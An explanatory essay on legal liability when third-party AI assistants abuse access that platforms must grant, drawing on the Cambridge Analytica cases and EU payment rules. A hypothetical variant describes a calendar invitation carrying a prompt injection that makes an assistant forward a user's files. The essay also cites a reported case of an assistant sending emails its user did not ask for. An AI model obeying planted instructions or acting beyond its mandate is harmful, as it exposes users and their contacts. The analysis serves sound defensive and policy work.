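# Who is responsible when a third-party AI agent abuses access a platform was required to give

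## The parties, the permissions and three ways they are abused

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it, for example by reading messages, filling in forms, sending replies or paying bills. On a phone it can do little of this alone, because the data and functions it needs are in an operating system, mail account or bank account that another company runs. Those companies used to choose which outside programs to let in, but laws increasingly require them to give access. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) obliges gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission has designated under it, to open certain functions to competitors. A Commission decision of July 2026 applies that obligation to rival AI assistants' access to Google's Android system. Mandated access is access that a company must give by law or official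 order.

If an assistant abuses such access, somebody has to stop it, repair the damage and pay. Any of four parties might be responsible, and each has a plausible reason to blame the others.

### The four parties and the people outside

The user has the accounts and data, and gives the agent a delegated permission, meaning authority to read that data or act in the user's name. The agent vendor builds and sells the agent. The model developer trains the AI model the agent runs on. The platform operator runs the operating system, service or account that the agent accesses.

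One company can hold several of these roles, as Google holds three when its own assistant, Gemini, runs on Android. But most agents depend on another company's model. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which accompanies a survey of 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025, reports that only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers run their own models, while most agents use the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The survey concluded that in this chain "no single entity bears clear responsibility". It relied on public documents and was concerned with the difficulty of evaluating such products, so this is not a legal finding. A court would still face the same division, because the company that writes an agent's software usually cannot see how another company trained the model.

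The agent itself is not a fifth party that could be held responsible. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, states in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents are not legal entities and that an organisation using one stays responsible for how it handles personal data.

The parties also include people who never chose the agent. An assistant that reads someone's mail also reads what their friends, doctor and colleagues wrote, and the ICO notes that a useful personal assistant may need information about the people its user deals with. These outsiders saw no consent screen and may not know the assistant exists. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the right to let software act in one's accounts, would protect them through disclosure, logging and accountability rules. They have little other protection, because they never gave a permission they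 could withdraw.

### How one permission travels

Ana, a hypothetical user, installs an assistant that competes with Google's on her Android phone and lets it read her mail and calendar, act in her apps and make payments. A small company sells the assistant and rents the model it runs on from a large developer. Google is the platform operator for her phone and mail, and her bank is the platform operator for her payment account.

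When an outside app asks for data in a Google account, Google shows the user a list of the data requested and asks for consent. According to Google's help pages, an app with permission for the calendar alone cannot read contacts or photos, and users can sometimes set an end date for access. At this point only Ana can refuse the request, narrow it or limit how long it lasts, but she knows very little yet about what the assistant will do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, predicts that users will face thousands of such requests as agents multiply and will start approving them by reflex.

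Google then gives the assistant a token. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2023), the IETF's draft of the internet standard for this kind of delegation, defines an access token as a credential that has a particular scope and lifetime. Before tokens, users gave apps their passwords and could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. With tokens, the platform operator checks each request against the scope, can log it, and can cancel one app's token without affecting the others.

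A phone's operating system can also give an AI assistant direct access to a function. The European Commission's explanatory page on the Android decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists actions inside apps, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting, and screen automation, in which the assistant opens an app in a separate virtual window and imitates the user's taps. Screen automation gives much less selective access. South points out that agents working through the screen bypass the permission checks built into an API, the formal interface through which programs request data from each other. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), likewise notes that an agent that sees the screen and moves the cursor can reach whatever the user can reach. The platform operator can switch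 screen automation off entirely but would struggle to allow it in a calendar app while blocking it in a banking app.

Older permission systems can handle the cases described so far. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that their designers assumed a person would consent at the time and that access would involve a single hop from one client to one server. Ana's assistant breaks both assumptions because it may act at three in the morning, when she is unlikely to be there to consent, and it passes on what it reads.

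The assistant sends Ana's request and the relevant emails to the model on the model developer's servers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, counts this as a disclosure that needs its own authorisation, because a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. The vendor decides what to send and can remove names first. The model developer receives the text and can log it, filter it or decline to answer. Google takes no part in the exchange and ordinarily sees none of it. If the model runs on the phone itself, the text is not sent to the model developer, who then sees no more of it than Google does.

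The model returns text that can include instructions to use a tool, such as to send a reply or pay someone. Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that these instructions are only recommendations, and that the vendor's software determines whether and how to carry them out, however inappropriate they are. He bases this on Promise Theory, his own account of how independent actors cooperate, which no court has to adopt. Even without the theory, the vendor can add a check before its software acts on the model's output, and a vendor whose software executes everything the model returns made that choice when it designed the product.

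Finally, the agent acts, and Google or the bank receives a request with valid credentials. South reports that services often log such a request exactly as if the user had made it, which leaves nothing to examine in a dispute. The white paper proposes a token that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it. Without such a token, the bank's records will show Ana making every payment herself. An agent can also use a standard method to send a confirmation request to the user's device before a risky step and wait for the answer.

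Ana can withdraw the permission on her account page at any time, and Google can cancel it too. The app then loses access, but Google tells users that they may have to ask the other company to delete the data it already has. Zhou and Zhang add that stored results can remain after access to their source ends, and that a second agent may carry on with a task after the first has changed its plan. *Delegation Rights* proposes that revocation should also halt pending actions and, where the law provides for it, trigger deletion. A platform operator cannot do that from its own side. Once the data are on the vendor's servers, only the vendor can delete them, though somebody with the legal power can compel it to.

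### Ana's case in three variants

In variant A, deliberate misuse, the vendor keeps the names, addresses and messages of Ana's contacts, builds profiles from them and sells the profiles. Ana's permission covered every reading of her mail, and Google's log shows an assistant reading mail, as an honest one would. The vendor misuses the data afterwards, on machines that neither Ana nor Google can inspect. Google offers a form for reporting apps that misuse data, but Ana would first have to discover the misuse. Her contacts, who bear most of the harm, are even less likely to discover it.

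In variant B, hijacking, a stranger sends Ana a calendar invitation. Its description instructs any assistant that reads it to forward her files to an outside address, and the assistant does so. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a message, page or file and an agent that reads it wrongly obeys it as an instruction. It works because a language model takes in its user's orders and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Zhou and Zhang supply the missing distinction, between information that may influence a decision and information that carries authority. The assistant can properly rely on an invitation for the time of a meeting, but should not take orders from it about where to send files.

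The AEPD repeats a rule of thumb for this danger, the "rule of 2". Without a human check, an agent should do at most two of these three things: take in material from untrusted senders, reach sensitive data, and act on the outside world by itself. Ana's assistant does all three, and it would probably be of little use otherwise. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, an article for the policy site Tech Policy Press, observes that even moving a meeting may take reading an email, checking a calendar and sending a reply. She wants regulators to test assistants before they get access, using a malicious invitation, an attempted transfer to an unapproved service and a revoked calendar permission. In variant B the stranger is the obvious culprit, but probably nobody will ever find him, so the argument is about which of the remaining parties should have stopped him.

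In variant C, agent error, nobody intends any harm. Ana tells the assistant to pay Marta back for the holiday flat, but she knows two Martas, and the assistant sends €800 to the wrong one. The ICO expects errors of this kind because people describe tasks to an agent in ordinary language and leave much unsaid. It also mentions a simple precaution, a spending limit above which the agent must ask. Bologa cites a real case on a smaller scale, a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from their account after they had told it only to "continue". One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but it does illustrate the legal difficulty. A spoken sentence is a less clear record of what the user wanted than a tap on a button marked "pay", so the parties in variant C could argue for a long time over whether Ana authorised the payment at all.

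### Four meanings of "answering"

A company can be responsible for one of these events in four senses, and each may apply to a different company. A regulator may fine it, in which case the money goes to public funds and Ana receives none of it. A victim may claim compensation from it. It may have a duty to stop the abuse by cutting off access, deleting data or repairing the software, even if it did nothing wrong. Finally, a company that has paid the victim may have recourse, which is the right to recover all or part of the money from another party at fault.

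In variant A the vendor is the most natural party to fine, but Google can probably stop the abuse fastest, since it can cancel the assistant's access for every user at once. In variant C a fine hardly matters, because Ana wants her €800 back. If the bank refunds her, it may or may not be able to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the model developer. The order of these claims matters where liability is joint and several, because the victim may demand the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Victims will usually choose the richest, which must then pursue the others and bear the risk that a small vendor has gone bankrupt.

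Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. Two or more parties who decide this together are joint controllers and share the duties. A processor handles the data only on a controller's behalf and instructions. The AEPD's guide applies these roles to organisations that use agents. The organisation is the controller, and an outside model service that receives personal data for the task is its processor. If the service also uses the data for its own purposes, such as retraining its model, it is no longer only a processor. The guide does not cover agents used at home, as Ana's is. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so the controller is more likely to be one of the companies than Ana. In variant A, the vendor is clearly the controller for the profiles, because it alone decided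 to build them.

Platform operators have their own defence in the hosting exemption, under which a service is not liable for what others store on it as long as it does not know that the material is illegal. The exemption applies fairly well to the poisoned invitation in Ana's calendar, but much less well to opening a system function to the assistant that reads the invitation.

Economists who study liability often ask instead who was the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For the €800, that might be the vendor, which could have asked for confirmation of any new payee, or Ana, who could have set a limit. The ICO says members of the public are unlikely to know how to set up and maintain an agent's controls without help, so suppliers have to provide products that are fit for the people who buy them. That is a reason not to place too much of the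 responsibility on Ana.

### When the platform may not refuse

A party that is free to refuse access can fairly be blamed for whom it admits. Facebook had that freedom with the app that supplied data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Burgess relies on the same freedom when he holds the model provider responsible for the requests it accepts, and the agent's builder for the instructions it carries out. His reason in both cases is: "It doesn't have to." A gatekeeper under an access order has to grant access, which removes the basis for blaming it for letting this vendor in. It can still be at fault for how it runs the access, for instance if it issues tokens broader than the task needs, keeps poor logs or ignores reports of abuse.

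How much control the platform loses depends on the order. An access regime may allow certification, a check that an agent meets set conditions before it receives sensitive access. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis of the Android decision, finds that Google keeps a certification power over the most sensitive functions and may suspend an assistant on evidence of serious harm. Google therefore keeps some control, even though it competes with the assistants it would be judging. Bologa notes that incumbents have a commercial interest in making openness look dangerous, but that a security objection may still be sound. Liability rules also affect how Google would use this power, since it has a reason to fail rivals on thin grounds if it must pay for every abuse it could have screened out, and little reason to vet them closely if it never pays.

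## Cambridge Analytica: who was punished when access was given freely

Facebook chose to share its users' data with outside apps, though no law required it to, because apps attracted users, who in turn attracted advertisers. One of those apps passed the data it obtained to Cambridge Analytica, and regulators and users in at least four countries then tried to hold someone responsible. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc* (Rennie, 2024), a unanimous judgment of Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, contains one of the fullest accounts of the affair.

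### How one quiz reached 87 million people

In 2007 Facebook launched Platform, which let other companies build apps that ran inside Facebook. By 2013 it offered 41 million apps. They got their data through an interface called Graph API, whose first version let an app ask the person installing it for permission to read their information and their friends' information. The installer saw a list of the data requested and a link to the app's privacy policy, and could refuse. The friends saw no such request. To keep their information from the app, they had to find a setting called "Information Accessible Through Your Friends", or switch off apps altogether, before anyone they knew installed anything.

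Facebook's contract with developers let an app request only the data it needed to work and use friends' data only as part of the installing user's experience. It also banned developers from selling any of the data. But Facebook admitted that it checked only whether the link to an app's privacy policy led to a working page, and never what the policy said. Its own figures showed that 46% of developers had not reviewed Facebook's policies since launching their apps.

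Aleksandr Kogan, then an academic at the University of Cambridge, launched a personality quiz called thisisyourdigitallife in November 2013. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook later estimated that the app might have obtained the data of up to 87 million people, or roughly 320 for each installation. Kogan sold data to Cambridge Analytica, which used it to build psychological profiles for targeting American voters with political messages.

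In Canada, 272 people installed the quiz, yet Facebook estimated that it may have exposed the data of more than 600,000 Canadians, according to CIPPIC (2026), a public interest law clinic that intervened in the Canadian case. The Australian regulator counted 53 installers and about 311,000 people affected. That is more than 5,800 people per installer, and Facebook limits users to 5,000 friends, so the app must have reached many of those Australians through friends abroad. Even perfect consent screens for the 53 Australian installers could have left most of these people exposed.

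### What Facebook knew between 2014 and 2018

In April 2014 Facebook introduced a second version of the interface, which ended most access to friends' data. It also began reviewing apps that wanted more than a basic profile. Existing apps could carry on under the old rules for a year. Kogan applied for additional data under the new rules, but Facebook refused because the data would not improve the quiz for its users. A Facebook witness later described such requests as "red flags", but nobody at the company followed this one up, and the quiz kept collecting friends' data.

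In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from Facebook. Facebook removed the quiz, asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been. It did not tell the affected users, and it did not suspend Kogan or Cambridge Analytica from Platform until March 2018, when the press was about to report that the data might still exist.

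By 2015 Facebook could no longer delete the data itself, just as Google could not delete data from the servers of the company that sells Ana her assistant. Facebook could still have warned the people affected, but for more than two years it withheld what had happened to their data, which they needed to know to complain or sue.

### Who paid, and on what theory

The first large penalty was for breaking promises Facebook had made in 2012, when it settled an earlier privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Facebook accepted an order not to misrepresent how much control users had over their information or how much access outsiders had to it. The Department of Justice told the court in the later case that Facebook had also agreed to maintain a privacy programme designed to address the risks of giving developers access to user data.

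The government alleged in July 2019 that Facebook had repeatedly broken that order. It said Facebook's settings misled people about how to keep their data from their friends' apps, and that many users were unaware of the sharing. A summary on the legal site JD Supra stresses how convoluted the steps were for friends to opt out. Facebook had also announced in 2014 that it would end access to friends' data, but continued it for some developers until 2018. According to the complaint, Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access, and how strictly it enforced its rules often depended on how much money a developer brought in.

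Facebook settled for $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC cannot normally fine a company for a first deception, so the penalty depended on the 2012 order. A platform operator with an equally carelessly designed interface but no earlier order would probably have been required to change its practices but not fined.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought a parallel case. Facebook had warned in its filings that developers might misuse data, although it had known since 2015 that one of them had. It paid $100 million, again without admitting wrongdoing. The case was about disclosure to investors rather than users' privacy as such, so a company that promptly told its shareholders about the same misuse would not have been liable under this theory.

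In Britain, the ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018 for a lack of transparency and for failing to keep data secure, because it had not adequately checked the apps using its platform. This was the smallest of the penalties, though it rested most directly on the duty to vet outsiders. It was also the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied because the events predated the GDPR and its fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Facebook appealed, then settled in 2019 without admitting liability.

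American users brought their own class action in California. In 2019 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Facebook's argument that people have no privacy interest in what they have shown their friends, but he partly accepted its argument on consent. He held that California law required him to treat users as having read the terms they clicked on, although everyone knew that almost none of them had. Users who joined after Facebook's terms explained in 2009 that friends could share their data with apps had therefore agreed to that sharing. They had not agreed to let apps use the data however they liked, and that claim went forward with several others. Facebook settled for $725 million in 2022, and the payments that began in 2025 came to about $30 a person.

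The Australian regulator sued Facebook in 2020, alleging that it had disclosed data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for and had not taken reasonable steps to protect it. The case ended in December 2024 with no admission by Facebook and a A$50 million fund for Australians who had installed the quiz or had a friend who did. Claimants did not have to prove that Cambridge Analytica had received their data. That matters for Ana's contacts, who could seldom show where a copied message ended up.

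The largest sum by far is also the most recent. New Mexico sued in 2021 over statements by Facebook and its leadership about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. According to *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026), the jurors held that the failure to protect data had affected the state's entire population of more than two million. *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they found 26 of 29 statements misleading and counted more than 43 million violations by multiplying the number of statements by the size of their audience. The judge calculated that state law, which allows up to $5,000 per violation, would support more than $219 billion. On 21 October 2026 he ordered Meta, as the company is now called, to pay $25 billion. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading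 consumers* (Picchi) quotes his finding of "a coherent strategy designed to mislead the public".

The award works out to roughly $12,000 per resident, and the money goes to the state's schools. Meta has said it will appeal. It had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion and argued that the state never proved that any consumer was misled. The award penalizes Facebook for its statements, including some about content moderation, rather than for giving Kogan access. The Straits Times reports that six other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims in August 2026 for $459.2 million, as part of a much larger agreement about teenagers' mental health.

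The people who took and used the data were punished far less. The FTC alleged that Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, had deceived the quiz takers. Many people paid to take the survey had been unwilling to share their Facebook profiles, so the app displayed a promise not to download their names or other identifying information, but it downloaded them anyway. Kogan and Nix settled in 2019. They had to delete the data and anything derived from it, and not deceive people in similar ways again, but they paid no fine. Cambridge Analytica had already entered insolvency and stopped trading. It never answered the complaint, so the FTC issued a similar order against it.

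| Who answered | To whom | Theory of fault | Result | What users received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | FTC, 2019 | Broken promises and poor policing of developers, in breach of the 2012 order | $5 billion and a 20-year order, no admission | Nothing |
| Facebook | SEC, 2019 | Misleading investors about a misuse it knew of | $100 million, no admission | Nothing |
| Facebook | ICO (UK), 2018–2019 | Lack of transparency, insufficient checks on apps | £500,000, no admission | Nothing |
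| Facebook | US users, settled 2022 | Sharing beyond consent, failure to restrict what apps did | $725 million, no admission | About $30 each |
| Facebook | Australian regulator, 2020–2024 | Disclosure for another purpose, weak safeguards | A$50 million, no admission | Payments from the fund |
| Facebook | Canadian Privacy Commissioner, since 2020 | Invalid consent, weak safeguards | Declaration of breach, on hold during appeal | Nothing so far |
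| Meta | New Mexico, 2021–2026 | Misleading statements to consumers | $25 billion, appeal announced | Nothing directly |
| Kogan and Nix | FTC, 2019 | Deceiving quiz takers | Deletion and conduct orders, no fine | Nothing |
| Cambridge Analytica | FTC, 2019 | Deceiving quiz takers | Deletion and conduct order, no fine | Nothing |

Facebook paid roughly $5.9 billion in the federal, British, class-action and Australian settlements. Only about an eighth of that was for users, before lawyers' fees. No proceeding in the table divided the loss between Facebook and the people who had deceived it. If Ana's contacts had been among the 87 million people affected, they would have found that the wrongdoers were penniless or had not been fined, and they would have had to seek compensation from Facebook.

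### Do a platform's duties end when the data leave?

Most of these cases ended in settlements, which do not decide points of law, but the Canadian case has not settled. *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, identifies two questions in it: what makes consent meaningful, and how far an organisation must monitor the third parties to which it discloses personal information. The second matters more to a platform operator, because a broad duty to monitor would make it answerable for systems it does not run.

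The Canadian statute, PIPEDA, requires an organisation to protect personal information with safeguards that suit its sensitivity. The Federal Court dismissed the Privacy Commissioner's case in 2023, holding that Facebook's duty to safeguard information ended once it had disclosed the information to an app. The judge reasoned that the statute covers information under an organisation's control, and that it applies equally to a social media giant and to the local bank or car dealership. He also thought that, even if the duty did continue, the Commissioner had brought too little evidence that Facebook's contracts and enforcement were inadequate, and that businesses may generally expect the people they contract with to be honest.

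The Court of Appeal reversed this in September 2024, but it did not make Facebook responsible for data in Kogan's hands. Rennie agreed with the lower court that the safeguarding duty concerns an organisation's "internal handling" of data, and that Facebook's conduct after the disclosure was not legally relevant to a breach. He faulted Facebook's earlier conduct, because it had let in millions of apps without reading their privacy policies and had ignored the red flag of 2014. He used its inaction after December 2015 only as supporting evidence that it had been careless all along.

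Yet he also concluded that Facebook broke the law by failing to monitor and enforce the privacy practices of apps operating on Platform, and monitoring seems to be something done after disclosure. The two statements can be reconciled by looking at how the interface worked, although the judgment does not spell this out. Apps collected data repeatedly, so checking how an app had used earlier data helped protect the data it might collect next. On that reading, the duty to safeguard each item ends when it is disclosed to the app, but continues for everything the app can still reach.

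In variant A of Ana's case, Google would then not be responsible for the messages already on the vendor's servers. But it would have to act on signs that the vendor was selling profiles, because the vendor could still access her mailbox. If Google received a credible complaint in March and cancelled the token in September, it would be responsible for the six months in between. This rule seems workable, but it does little for people whose data an app copies in full on the first day.

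The Federal Court's rule was about data that Facebook had disclosed lawfully, but Rennie held that this disclosure was unlawful because the consent was invalid. Friends had at most agreed to "an unknown disclosure, to an unknown app, at an unknown time". The installers' consent was also invalid. Facebook's two documents ran to about 13,600 words, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told the US Senate that most people probably did not read them in full. Nobody taking a quiz would have understood that the app might sell their friends' data for political targeting. Rennie added that where a reasonable person would not have understood what they were agreeing to, no effort by the company can make the consent valid. So what he said about a platform's duties after a *lawful* disclosure may carry less weight than it first appears.

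Chhabria had reached the opposite conclusion on much the same terms of service because the two judges had to apply different laws. Rennie acknowledged that the result might have been different if contractual consent were all that counted. The Canadian approach would help Ana's contacts more than the Californian one, though email isn't quite like a Facebook profile. Facebook held the friends' information because they had given it to Facebook, whereas a friend who emails Ana has sent the message to Ana herself. She could argue that she may show her own mail to anyone she likes, including software.

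Facebook raised three practical defences, all of which a platform operator would raise again today. The first was that reading every app's privacy policy was practically impossible. Rennie accepted that this might be true but said Facebook had created the problem itself, and compared the company to a bar, which cannot invite customers in for profit and then complain that there are too many to look after. This defence is also weaker now, because after the scandal Facebook investigated millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands. The second defence was that Facebook could rely on developers to honour their contracts. Rennie accepted this only up to a point, because a bad actor will not honour a contract. Reading the quiz's privacy policy might have been enough to catch the problem, since its terms conflicted with Facebook's rules.

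Facebook's third defence was that the regulator had approved the design. The Commissioner had investigated Facebook's apps in 2008 and 2009, dropped a recommendation to prohibit the disclosure of friends' data, and wrote to Facebook in 2010 that it had met its commitments. Rennie had some sympathy with this argument but rejected it because the letter had also urged Facebook to improve its oversight, the technology had changed since, and an equivocal statement could not stop the Commissioner from enforcing the statute years later.

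Facebook appealed. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, the Court of Appeal's order was put on hold, the Supreme Court agreed in June 2025 to take the case, and nine judges heard it on 19 March 2026 and reserved their decision. The docket listed no judgment by early September, and in late October the Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026), written by a privacy lawyer, still treated the case as open. The blog also noted that the Commissioner's new children's privacy code, which makes consent depend on the individual's capacity, fits poorly with his arguments against Facebook.

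The Commissioner argues that courts should interpret the statute dynamically as technology changes, according to MLex's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada weighs in with Supreme Court over Facebook breach* (2025). Swift (2026), in *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court*, reports that Facebook's lawyer was often on the defensive during about three hours of argument, but questions from the bench are a poor guide to a ruling. Even a complete victory for the Commissioner might change little at first. The Court of Appeal granted only a declaration and left remedies for later, because the events were ten years old and Facebook said it had since changed its practices. The Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told MLex that the next step after a win would be a discussion with Facebook.

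### What the 2019 order makes Facebook do about developers

The American settlement imposed a duty to monitor, while the Canadian courts disagreed over whether one existed. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC then added its terms, which last for twenty years, to the 2012 order.

Every outside developer that receives user data must certify each year that it complies with Facebook's terms, and must state its purpose for each type of data it wants. Facebook must refuse or end access to any type of data the developer does not certify. Facebook must also monitor developers with manual reviews and automated scans, and must run audits or technical tests at least once a year. When deciding how to respond to a violation, it may consider only how serious the violation was, the developer's history or malice, and the applicable law. This restriction addresses the allegation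 that Facebook had treated profitable developers more leniently.

The order also requires Facebook to report any "Covered Incident" within thirty days. The FTC defines this as an incident in which Facebook has confirmed that a developer obtained or used, or probably obtained or used, the data of 500 or more users in violation of Facebook's terms. A payment to the wrong Marta would fall far below that threshold, while a vendor selling its customers' address books would quickly pass it. The thirty days start only when Facebook has confirmed the violation, so the reporting duty is worth little without the audits.

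Certification is the weakest part, because a dishonest developer will certify whatever is required. Kogan had already promised by contract not to sell data, and he and Cambridge Analytica both gave assurances that they had deleted the data. The yearly statement does help in judging whether an app needs the data it collects. A quiz, for example, has no plausible need for the political views of its users' friends. This works much less well for a general assistant. Ana's assistant needs her mail, calendar and payments to do what she asks, and its vendor would declare those same needs whether or not it secretly sold profiles.

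Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it left Facebook's business model and therefore its incentives unchanged. The order's definition of an outside developer also excludes transfers that a user starts under a data portability protocol or standard. Its vetting duties, the strictest of the period, therefore do not cover data that leave at the user's own request. Such transfers are much closer to what Ana does than to what Kogan did.

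### The researchers Facebook shut out

A platform can also use its duty to keep outsiders away from data as an excuse. In 2021, researchers at New York University were studying political advertising on Facebook with volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension copied the adverts the volunteers saw and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. In August, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying it was acting to stop unauthorised scraping in line with its privacy programme under the FTC order.

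Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote publicly to Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate. The order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Facebook had not asked the FTC before invoking it. A Facebook spokesman then conceded that the order had not required the accounts to be disabled.

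Facebook's concern had some apparent basis. It said the extension collected information about people who had never installed it, which was also the problem with Kogan's quiz. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose adverts were public anyway, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and supported them. Facebook also had an obvious interest in not being studied, and an outsider could hardly have told which motive prevailed. The FTC could correct the record so quickly only because it had issued the order itself. Even then, its letter did not oblige Facebook to let the researchers back in.

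If Google cites its legal duties as a reason to refuse access to a rival assistant, someone with authority over those duties will need to be ready to contradict Google just as quickly.

### A door that Facebook had opened itself

The case against Facebook relied on the fact that it had invited the apps in. Rennie rejected the plea of impossibility for that reason, which he illustrated with his comparison with a bar. A gatekeeper under an access order has invited nobody, and is more like a landlord whom the council has told to house a particular tenant. It would also have a stronger version of the defence that failed in Canada. Google can cite a binding decision that specifies which functions it must open, whereas Facebook had only one lukewarm letter from a regulator.

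Some of the theories used to hold Facebook responsible still apply when the law requires a platform to give access. A platform operator that promises users more control than they have is deceiving them, regardless of who decided to give the access, and one that ignores a credible report of abuse has made that choice itself. The theory about screening is harder to apply. Facebook's most effective fix was to end access to friends' data, and the FTC's was to make Facebook turn away any developer that would not certify compliance with its policies. A gatekeeper cannot close a function that the law requires it to open, and EU law limits how far it may vet those who ask to use it.

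Facebook earned money from its apps and policed them too little. Penalties designed to correct that could give Google even more reason to turn away its rivals.

None of these cases involved an honest developer, either. Kogan broke the rules deliberately, as the vendor does in variant A. Nobody had to decide who pays when a stranger uses a calendar invitation to hijack an honest developer's assistant, or when the assistant sends €800 to the wrong Marta. No company had a role like the model developer's.

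## The first access duties that came with liability rules, 2017 to 2026

European banks had to give outside software access to their customers' accounts years before Google had to open Android to rival assistants. The same law also established who must refund an unauthorized payment. Regulators and legislators in Europe, the United States and Australia have since addressed the same problem for other kinds of access, but they have disagreed widely about how much of the risk should stay with the company required to give access.

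### Banks refund first and recover the money later

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), known as PSD2, has applied since January 2018. It gives anyone with an online payment account the right to use a payment initiation service, a company that sends payment orders to the bank at the customer's request. The bank must treat those orders like the customer's own and cannot demand a contract with the service first, so in practice it cannot charge for access. The bank may refuse a service access only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access by that service. It must then tell the customer, report the incident to the regulator immediately, and restore access when the reasons no longer exist.

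National regulators, rather than banks, decide who may enter this market. An applicant needs a licence, €50,000 of initial capital, a written security policy and a procedure for handling incidents. It also needs professional indemnity insurance, or a comparable guarantee, to cover what it may owe for unauthorised or faulty payments. A bank therefore never has to certify a competitor, whereas Google may do so under the Android decision.

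Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant has such a licence, and she notices on Monday that €800 has gone to the wrong Marta. Although the assistant made the mistake, she complains to her bank, which cannot send her to the vendor instead. She must complain without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the payment. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities.

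The bank then seeks compensation from the vendor, which must pay immediately if it is liable. The vendor must prove that its own part of the transaction was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of any "technical breakdown or other deficiency". That will be difficult for a vendor whose software confused two people with the same first name. If the vendor has no money, its insurer should pay, and the bank bears any loss the insurance doesn't cover. Ana keeps her refund in every case. The directive has no special rule for model developers, so a vendor that blames the model would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer.

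Ana may have to pay up to €50 of an unauthorised payment, but only if somebody used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. If a thief had sent the €800 from her phone, she would normally get back at least €750, and all of it if she could not have noticed the theft before the payment. She would get nothing back if she had acted fraudulently or been grossly negligent with her login details. If the bank did not require strong customer authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity such as a PIN and a phone, she would bear no loss unless she had committed fraud. The €50 share should not apply to the payment the assistant sent to the wrong Marta, because nobody stole anything.

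### Did Ana authorise the €800?

The bank owes this refund only for unauthorised payments. Under the directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented, in a form agreed with the payment company, to that payment or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can give that consent through a payment initiation service.

Ana's bank could argue that by leaving the assistant to find Marta's account, she had consented to whichever account it found. Ana could answer that she had consented only to paying Marta.

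The bank's approval screen will often settle whether Ana consented. For an online payment, the bank must normally use strong authentication tied to a specific amount and payee. If Ana approved a screen that showed €800 and the wrong Marta's full name, she will struggle to deny that she consented. But an assistant that needs her approval for every payment saves her little work, and the authentication rules have exceptions, such as for payees on the customer's list of trusted recipients at the bank. If both Martas are on Ana's list, the assistant can pay either of them without asking her.

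Several law firms have noticed the gap. Pinsent Masons, writing about the similar British rules, points out that a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single payment. It suggests regulators could split authorisation into stages, the first being the user's permission to act within set limits. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to concentrate on whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the problem as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome.

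Ana's reading fits the directive better when there was no approval screen. The text requires consent to the transaction itself, and the payee is an essential part of any transaction. It also forbids a payment initiation service from changing the payee or the amount. The bank or vendor may also need to show more than that the order came with valid credentials. But the parties agree on the form of consent between themselves, which weakens her case. A vendor could write terms in which customers consent in advance to any payee the assistant selects, and Ana would then have to argue that the term is unfair to consumers.

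Ana could also claim that the bank executed the payment incorrectly, but this would probably fail. Under the directive, a bank that pays the account number in the order has executed the payment correctly, even if the number belongs to the wrong person. The bank then only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If the wrong Marta refuses to return it, Ana can sue her.

Ana's claim would be much stronger if the invitation in variant B had made the assistant send money to a stranger, because she never asked for any payment. But the stranger in that example took her files, and the directive's refund rules only restore money to a payment account.

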